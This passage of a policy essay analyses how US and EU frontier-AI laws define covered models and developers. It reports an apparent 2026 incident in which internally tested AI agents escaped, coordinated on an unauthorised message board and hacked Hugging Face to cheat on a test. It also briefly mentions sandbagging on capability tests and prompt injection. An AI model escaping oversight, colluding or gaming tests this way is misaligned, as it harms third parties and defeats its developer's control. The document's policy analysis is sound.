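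The number of models covered matters most if officials are supposed to examine each one. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models for the EU has 36 people. A team that size could probably get to know 33 models, but not several hundred. Maldonado adds that developers of harmless models would have to pay for risk frameworks, audits and reports that benefit nobody.

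A model far behind the frontier in 2030 may not be harmless. Training methods improve, so a developer that uses 10²⁶ operations in 2030 will probably get a much more capable model than Grok-3. Including 200 models is a mistake if the law is meant to give officials early warning of what the leading developers are building. But if it is meant to cover every model above some level of danger, the threshold may even be too high.

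### Cost and capability as alternatives

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of California's vetoed SB 1047. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The performance test would have covered capable models that used little compute, while the cost test would have excluded large models once they became cheap to train.

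A cost floor keeps small firms outside the law as chips get cheaper, but it also exempts dangerous models that are cheap to train. Cost is also harder to determine than compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* states that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost over $100 million at the time, so a $100 million floor would have exempted nobody at first. Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental, in which case the floor could have exempted a model just over the compute threshold. SB 1047 would have left developers to make a reasonable assessment of the cost at market prices. New York's law also had a $100 million floor until amendments removed it in March 2026.

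Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This is closer to what legislators are worried about, because it would cover a distilled model that can break into company networks and leave out a huge model that can't. Tests of hacking ability have also improved greatly since 2024, when Heim and Koessler noted that the first paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities was only about a year old.

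However, a capability test comes too late to guide precautions during training. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result, a developer can choose favourable tests, and a model may deliberately underperform. Capability tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's models have already beaten AISI's Zero Energy network.

A law might apply only once a developer knows that its model can help make a biological weapon. Testing for that ability could then bring expensive new duties, and a developer that never ran the test could truthfully say it knew of no such ability. The law would therefore discourage research that might prevent an attack.

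Legislators can reduce this incentive by making the test compulsory or by having outsiders run it. They can also word the trigger so that developers can't avoid it by not knowing what their models can do. Biden's order covered models that show dangerous abilities "or could be easily modified to exhibit" them, and the May 2024 version of SB 1047 used a standard of what one could reasonably expect of a model. But a compulsory test needs a rule for which models to test. Testing every small model on the market would be absurd, so the legislature will probably end up choosing them by compute or something like it.

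### Letting a regulator move the line

Another option is to keep compute as the criterion but change the number. The AI Act already requires the Commission to amend its threshold when technology makes this necessary, and Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They thought compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

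It is unclear whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, since the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Cheaper chips and a shortage of evaluators are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that society may learn to cope with a given ability, for example because defenders get AI tools of their own, which would also justify a higher threshold.

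A formula could adjust the compute threshold automatically. Erben and colleagues discuss one that would keep it at a tenth of the largest known training run. If somebody trained a model with 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the law could stop covering a model because a competitor had built a bigger one, even though the first model was no less dangerous. Companies would also find it harder to predict whether the law would apply to them.

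### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes researcher Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that this misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they think should only identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers of those models would notify the regulator and test for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine which safeguards the models need. They argue that most rules about AI, including those on discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute.

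Other regulators also use a simple first test to decide when a fuller assessment is needed. Heim and Koessler mention the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether contamination exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full assessment of the ecological risk. They argue that the cruder the first test is, the less burdensome the duties it directly triggers should be. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone, but write that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as a first filter.

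Using the compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to over-inclusion. If 200 models exceed the threshold and most prove harmless, their developers will have paid for a notification and some tests. It is a much weaker answer to under-inclusion, because models that the filter misses, as it would have missed QwQ-32B and R1, are never examined more closely.

The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to candidates. The Commission can consider test results and how many people and businesses use the model. Officials still have to notice the model first, which will be hard if many small developers can produce one. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, so a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer is not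 a frontier model under that law, whatever it can do, until the legislature changes the definition.

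## Regulating the company rather than the model

A law triggered by compute, training cost or capability has to classify models one at a time. In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed classifying companies instead. Under their proposal, the law would cover a developer based on the scale of its AI research, whatever the properties of its latest model. Ball has since worked at the White House. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which such a law would almost certainly cover.

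### A line at $1 billion of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute treats a company as a covered frontier developer if it spent more than $1 billion on "covered" research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research and development is, roughly, work meant to produce general-purpose models, trained on large and varied data, that could match or surpass typical human reasoning. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or require a company to meet two tests at once.

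Measuring a whole company's spending avoids several of the arguments about how to count training compute. Abandoned training runs, failed experiments and synthetic data all cost money, so they count, whichever model they contributed to. Legislators also don't have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and repackage old ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that two models may differ by only a little fine-tuning, so it suggests regulating developers or "model families". Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to increase capabilities substantially, whether or not it called the result a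 new model.

Companies may also find spending hard to hide. Ball told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that companies track research spending accurately because it is tax-deductible, and that if anything they overstate it. But a large technology company's tax return presumably doesn't separate research on general-purpose AI from research on advertising or self-driving cars. A regulator would need separate accounts, and a company just over the spending threshold would have a reason to reclassify some of its AI research.

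### Banks and medicines

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two ways American law handles risky products. Drug regulators examine each medicine. Developing one takes years, the process changes little from year to year, and once the pills have left the factory, nothing the manufacturer does normally makes them more dangerous. A bank, by contrast, provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal controls can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Much of financial regulation therefore applies to the institution, and often depends on its size. For example, Bommasani and colleagues note that the Federal Reserve scrutinizes American banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets.

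Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank. Hundreds of millions of people may use its system while attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. For example, someone might plant text on a website that tricks an AI agent into revealing its user's private information. A model that passed every test before release could be unsafe a month later, so the developer has to keep monitoring it.

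The comparison works best for models that developers run on their own computers. An open-weight model is more like the pill, because its publisher cannot recall it. Even in finance, supervising institutions is only part of the system. The paper's notes mention consumer protection laws that regulate particular financial products (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Dangers that belong to no single model

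The main argument for regulating the company rather than the model is that some dangers do not come from the features of any one model. Suppose a developer discovers a far more efficient way to train AI but guards the method badly, and a foreign government steals it and trains a powerful model. Or suppose the developer fails to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that keep its research safe. Both could happen even if the developer's own models were safe.

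Other dangers depend on what surrounds a model. A developer might use one privately to trade on financial markets, and the risk would come partly from the company's trading strategy, staff and other software. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of them large enough to meet a compute threshold. Or it might own a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. The two might be dangerous together even if each would be fairly safe alone.

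If a law applies to the whole company, legislators can require the company to protect research secrets, vet staff, control in-house use and assess how its models work in combination, without first having to identify a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not recommend such duties, and write that it is not obvious how to regulate these practices, or whether to.

The worry about in-house use became much less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards escaped onto the open internet. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the agents hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company in an attempt to cheat on the test. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's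 Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models in that summer's incidents were not yet public. A law that applied only when a developer released a model would not yet have covered them.

However, these examples support company-wide duties more than a company trigger. A legislature can use a compute test to decide which companies to regulate and then regulate much of what those companies do, as California partly does with SB 53's rules on in-house use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this design would have many of the benefits they want, and call it a possible intermediate step. A pure company trigger would also cover a firm that spends $2 billion a year on teams of small models and has never trained a large one, though it is unclear whether any such firm exists.

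It is also unclear what the law should require of a covered company. In February 2026 Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that no specific legal constraints govern what developers do with AI systems that other AI systems helped to build. But he opposed setting standards then, because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones.

### Four firms and two lines

Some legislators prefer a revenue test to a spending test. The table applies both tests to four hypothetical firms, using thresholds of $1 billion in annual spending and $500 million in annual revenue.

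| Firm | AI research per year | Revenue per year | $1 billion spending line | $500 million revenue line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $8 billion | $20 billion | Caught | Caught |
| Newcomer with a cheap, capable model | $120 million | $15 million | Escapes | Escapes |
| Foreign internet group that publishes open-weight models | $600 million | $90 billion, mostly from other businesses | Escapes | Caught |
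| Bank that heavily fine-tunes another company's model | $300 million | $60 billion | Escapes | Caught |

The newcomer falls below both thresholds, even if its model is nearly as capable as the laboratory's and it employs nobody to work on safety. Legislators could lower the spending threshold to $100 million, but if all the research in the table counted towards it, the law would cover all four firms and probably many start-ups with harmless models.

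The foreign group may fall above or below the revenue threshold, depending on whether the law combines the revenue of related companies. A standalone publisher with the same research budget might fall below both thresholds, since it gives its main product away. Even if the law covers a foreign publisher, a regulator can do little to one with no staff, assets or customers in the country, and other companies can keep hosting its models. Governments may turn to other tools. In 2026, the US government used trade and sanctions powers during a dispute about Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. But as Truth on the Market points out, the government's complaints concerned smuggled chips and fraudulent API access, not the publication of weights.

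The bank shows why revenue cannot be the only test. Bommasani and colleagues warn that company-wide measures may catch huge firms in other industries that are merely exploring AI, because they don't separate AI work from the rest of the business. A revenue test alone would also catch supermarkets and airlines. Legislators therefore combine it with a test of the model, as in SB 53. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a federal draft that combines a $500 million revenue test with a compute test of 10²⁵ operations. The bank would very probably escape a combined test if only its own fine-tuning counted towards the compute total.

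The spending line might not cover the bank even if its AI budget rose to $2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition covers research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks, and a model fine-tuned on loan files to predict defaults has a much narrower purpose. A general assistant for every employee would be harder to classify. In either case, the bank may have made the model more dangerous, for example by training away some of its safeguards. Neither a spending line nor a combined test is designed to detect this.

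### When revenue comes late

Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that revenue is the fairest test. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, so they have an interest in who is exempt. They estimate that up to 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run, from experiments, failed attempts, data preparation and similar work. By that estimate, a start-up whose final run costs $100 million could have spent $1 billion in total, and might cross a research spending threshold before it had sold anything. A company with high revenue has found customers and can pay for lawyers and auditors.

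This is a good reason to use revenue if the aim is to spare firms that can't afford the duties. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that fits the law's purpose. If that purpose is to prevent disasters, a revenue threshold takes effect too late. A start-up could raise $3 billion, train a model that can break into company networks and test it carelessly before making its first sale. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover that start-up as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in the current year.

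Where the revenue threshold is set also matters. Appenzeller and Perault object to a Colorado proposal that would have exempted only developers with revenue below $5 million. They are more comfortable with a Texas proposal that set the threshold at $100 billion, which would exempt even the large laboratory in the table.

### Small firms and divided companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company trigger may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so they put more hope in using frontier models to protect critical infrastructure.

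In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan described this as a possible future. It has now at least partly arrived, since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, and this weakens their reply. A company trigger still makes sense for supervising the firms that reach each capability first, but it gives legislators no way to regulate newcomers below the spending threshold. In a note, they cautiously allow for a second trigger, which would cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities. That would bring back the difficulties of testing, but only for firms below the threshold.

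Good practice might also spread without a legal duty. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Ball hoped that methods for measuring and reducing risks at the frontier would reach enough responsible developers to make society resilient to the irresponsible ones. Some newcomers would surely copy such methods if they were cheap, but the most careless would have little reason to.

A company could also try to escape regulation by dividing itself. If the large laboratory split its $8 billion budget equally among ten subsidiaries, each would spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already has ways to deal with this. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, and banking law has tests for whether one firm controls another. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

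That seems right for sham subsidiaries, but ordinary business arrangements may cause more trouble. Appenzeller and Perault give the example of a developer that spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that cost another company $40 million. Under a company trigger, each firm would count only its own spending. This is easy to administer, but it lets a developer build on billions of dollars of other people's research and stay far below the threshold.

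### Company supervision in 2026

In 2026, the United States faced a practical choice between regulating AI companies as it regulates banks and approving AI models as it approves drugs. In May, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, discussed reported White House plans to vet frontier models before release, an arrangement they called an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. An executive order in June set up model testing that was officially voluntary. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises Ball's objection that the testing had become compulsory approval in practice, and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to pass.

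Ball proposed that developers publish safety frameworks and that government-certified private auditors check whether each developer follows its own. The audits would cover how a company controls the use of AI to build its next AI. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, doubts that enough people could do the work. He estimates that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers, and asks who would audit a laboratory instead of working in one. A company audited against its own framework might also write an undemanding one.

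By July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* was reporting that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Lawfare describes a version in which the rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and members could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development. Capture seems a particular danger if the members are a handful of companies that know far more about the technology than their supervisor. The government would still need a test for who must join, so the newcomer could escape this system too.

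### Room for rules about use

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to replace all others. Their proposal does not address single-purpose systems, such as software that only processes insurance claims or recognises faces. They also write that risk plans and impact assessments could be reasonable when a bank uses AI to decide loan applications or an insurer uses it to decide health claims. The bank in the table could therefore be exempt from frontier regulation but still have duties connected with its lending. They oppose a rule as broad as Texas's HB 1709. They argue that under that bill an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

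## Frontier-developer laws in the United States, enacted and proposed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the best-known early American bill on frontier AI. The votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. On September 29, 2025, he signed a milder bill, SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since adopted laws closely modelled on it. Some members of Congress want a federal law to override all three.

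### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and, as The Hill notes, more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could promptly shut the model down, according to Digital Trends. The bill also sought to make developers liable for severe harm their models caused. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* adds that the state attorney general could have sued over a breach of any provision.

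The bill would have imposed duties on companies that supplied the computing power for such training, as well as on developers, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field. Legislators had already softened the bill by dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for not considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", he wrote, as long as a large system performed them.

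DeepSeek's R1, released within months of the veto, supports Newsom's point about small models because its training compute fell far below the bill's threshold. But this is a reason to extend the law to more models while still covering the largest ones.

Newsom's point about use is weaker, at least against this bill. Suppose one customer uses a large model to write birthday poems and another uses it to break into company networks. The developer can't know during training which customers it will have, and it needs only one shutdown mechanism for both. His complaint would be much stronger against a law that required a separate assessment for each use, since the customer writing poems would then face precautions meant for the hacker.

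Newsom wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI in the previous 30 days.

SB 53 resolves neither of his objections. It uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, and its requirements depend no more on how people use a model. The biggest change was in what a covered company must do, which suggests that how demanding SB 1047's duties were mattered at least as much to its veto as which companies it covered.

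### SB 53 and the developer's own promises

The lower of SB 53's two tiers covers any company that meets the compute test, whatever its revenue. When such a company releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities.

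Only companies that also meet the $500 million revenue test must publish a safety framework, follow it and report on risks from using their models in-house. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, and only if a frontier model does one of the following:

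- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

If a model that writes clinical notes left a penicillin allergy out of one patient's summary, the error would fall far outside this definition. The same error would probably fall outside it even if it occurred in a thousand hospitals and killed 60 people, because careless omissions are not on the list.

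SB 53 also lets developers decide how safe their models must be. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for failing to do what it said it would.

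There is a reasonable case for letting companies write their own safety frameworks. Officials might write bad standards, and published frameworks let outsiders compare companies. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, so it can't quietly abandon a promise. The weakness is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise as little as possible.

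SB 53's civil penalties go up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek them. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a frontier model but no sales would have to report a critical incident, but would face no civil penalty under SB 53 if it failed to.

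In the findings that introduce the act, the California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It conceded that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that another law might then be needed. In effect, it accepted Newsom's worry about small models but postponed dealing with it.

### New York adds a regulator and Illinois adds auditors

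New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced most of the text with text from California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts and sets lower fines.

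The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, mainly adds a form of registration. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can require further reports without new legislation. This system is closer to the bank supervision that Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind than anything in SB 53, but the power to require more information does not let the office extend the law to new kinds of company.

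Illinois followed in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it was the third state to use the same core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

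The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the statute, which mostly means following its own framework, however undemanding. Still, an auditor can find out whether staff follow the written procedures, which nobody can learn from the company's website.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
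| Revenue trigger for full duties | More than $500 million a year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Safety framework, release reports, summaries of in-house risks, whistleblower protections | The same without whistleblower protections, plus registration and fees | The same as California, plus registration and fees |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
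| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for the framework and the audit |
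| Duties on modifiers and deployers | None below the compute trigger | None below the compute trigger | None below the compute trigger |

The law firm Latham & Watkins confirms the Illinois penalties and the delayed start for audits. New York and Illinois also limit these penalties to large developers, so the start-up with no sales would not face them in either state.

### What the state laws ask of modifiers and deployers

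The three laws require nothing of the medical software firm or the hospital. A modifier's own compute counts toward the threshold, but ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. One clause in New York's law might seem to cover a hospital, since it lets the state fine "any person" who operates a large frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But only large frontier developers have to file such a statement, so a court would very probably apply the clause only to them.

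Modifiers and deployers don't learn much from these laws either. They can read the release reports, but incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from public-records law. These acts don't require a developer that reports an incident to warn the companies that build on the model. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. A hospital could therefore run its notes software for months on a model that had deceived its own developer, and the eventual report would not identify the model.

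An incident report might show attackers where a system is weak, which justifies keeping reports off the internet. But that is a poor reason not to warn customers privately, since hospitals have to know that software is dangerous if legislators want them to switch it off.

All three laws open the reporting system to the public, so a nurse or a software engineer can send a report to the state. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review the others.

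All three acts expressly preserve duties under other laws, so an injured patient could still sue the hospital for negligence. New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, could blame a software firm's careless fine-tuning, even though the act imposes no duties on that firm.

### The first year of enforcement

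An early accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cyber risk. The group said the model had reached this level of risk but OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

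OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards were necessary only in a narrower set of cases, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". This problem is predictable when a law enforces a company's own promises, because the company writes the text and can argue for the reading that suits it best if the text is unclear.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much more serious test of SB 53. OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from an internal test, so no modifier or deployer was involved, and OpenAI is one of the few companies the law was written for. Yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, calls this a mistake.

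The definition of a critical safety incident probably explains why. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and an attack on a website for sharing models is unlikely to have caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that escaped during a hacking test meet these conditions.

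Other parts of SB 53 could still apply in principle. A large developer's framework must address in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must follow its framework and not mislead the public about doing so.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August. At the end of September he announced a subpoena of the company and said his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in November, and Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations.

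According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

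If OpenAI is right about that, a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped much. New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline both depend on what the developer knows, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. A duty to monitor in-house tests would address this directly, but SB 53 lets the developer decide what monitoring to do.

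The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 may still play a part. But the state's most prominent action against a frontier developer in 2026 relies, at least on its face, on laws that apply to any business. Bonta could use the same laws against a software firm or a private hospital. This gives some support to those who think existing law can deal with deployers, although the state filed the lawsuit four months after the attack, too late to prevent it, and has not yet won.

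### Proposals in Congress

The federal scheme, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, is officially voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the order sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. The director could include a small but dangerous model as soon as anyone noticed it, which no state can do. But a developer can't tell from the order's text whether the government will count its next model as a frontier model, whereas under the state laws it can calculate this before training begins.

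Members of Congress have proposed compulsory rules. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, is the most important for the states because of what it would preempt. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on developers and create a power to block models. The draft that Rijo describes, which would let courts halt models, sets a compute threshold at a tenth of the states'. A rich company could not avoid that draft's rules by training somewhat smaller models, though a poor company with a dangerous model could still fall outside them.

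A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. SB 53's findings state that collective safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care", but its operative sections never require them to. Under a duty of care, a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had followed a weak framework, because a court could decide that a reasonable company would have promised more.

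Critics can fairly object that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a frontier model. A developer might learn the answer from a judge several years after making its decisions, and that uncertainty might lead it to delay useful models or refuse customers in risky fields. It is also unclear how far the duty requires a developer to guard against what modifiers do. It might be reasonable to expect OpenAI to test whether fine-tuning through its own service removes safeguards, but much less reasonable to expect it to predict how a hospital's staff will read a summary.

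If a company could easily afford a $1 million fine, a power to block its models would work better than penalties. Before release, a blocking order would affect only the developer and perhaps a few testers, but a year later it could also disable the notes software in hundreds of hospitals, and a judge might hesitate to issue it. If the developer had published the weights, an order would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

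Other federal proposals include the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House and a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### How preemption would divide the field

The Great American AI Act would displace state laws on AI model development for three years but leave much of the law on AI use to the states. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are mainly about how companies develop and manage models, so they are the obvious candidates for displacement. A state law on when a hospital may rely on AI summaries would probably survive.

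Supporters of preemption have a good argument about scale. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it can't easily follow one set of training rules in Illinois and another in Texas. Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws, as written, apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which covers practically every major frontier developer in the world. Illinois legislators are therefore setting rules for companies in San Francisco, on behalf of users who mostly can't vote in Illinois. Federal agencies also know far more than any state about biological weapons and foreign hackers.

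States have applied much the same reasoning to their own cities. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Illinois reserved AI regulation for the state.

Opponents reply that Congress has had years to act. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation. If Congress replaces the state laws with something weaker, frontier developers will have fewer duties than they have now. AI can also change a great deal in three years, as the progress on AISI's hacking tests in 2026 alone suggests.

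The three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definitions. A company can comply with all three laws by reporting incidents within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filing two disclosure statements, which is a small expense for a firm with $500 million in revenue. The complaint about a patchwork of conflicting laws is therefore not very persuasive about current laws, though it is more persuasive as a forecast, because states that legislate later don't have to copy these ones.

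The states have also prepared for a federal law. California and New York can each designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer may then follow that rule instead, though New York still requires copies of the reports. In Illinois, a developer can satisfy the whole act by following a federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. Clauses like these remove much of the duplication without preemption, but they still let states add stricter duties, which many supporters of preemption most want to prevent.

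Dividing the field between development and use makes some sense, because training is a national activity, whereas hospitals, schools and landlords are local, and states already inspect and license many of them. But the software firm's work falls on both sides of the division. Fine-tuning a model on discharge letters is a kind of training, so a state rule about how to do it might count as a law on development. A rule that the firm must test its finished product before selling it to hospitals looks more like a law on use, although the firm might have to fine-tune the model again to pass the test.

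A determined state could exploit this by barring its hospitals from buying any software whose base model had not passed an independent audit. The rule would formally govern only hospital purchases, but it would put pressure on frontier developers almost as effectively as SB 315 does. Courts would have to decide whether the rule survived, and companies might not know the answer until much of the three years had passed.

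Preemption of this kind could also work against people who, like Ball and Ramakrishnan, prefer rules for a few large companies to rules for everyone who uses AI. If Congress stops states from regulating those companies, state legislators who are worried about AI will still want to act, and the only organisations left for them to regulate will be the ones that use it.

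## The case for duties on those who deploy AI

Lawmakers have reasons to regulate the organisations that use AI even if they are also free to regulate frontier developers. The argument for doing so has four premises:

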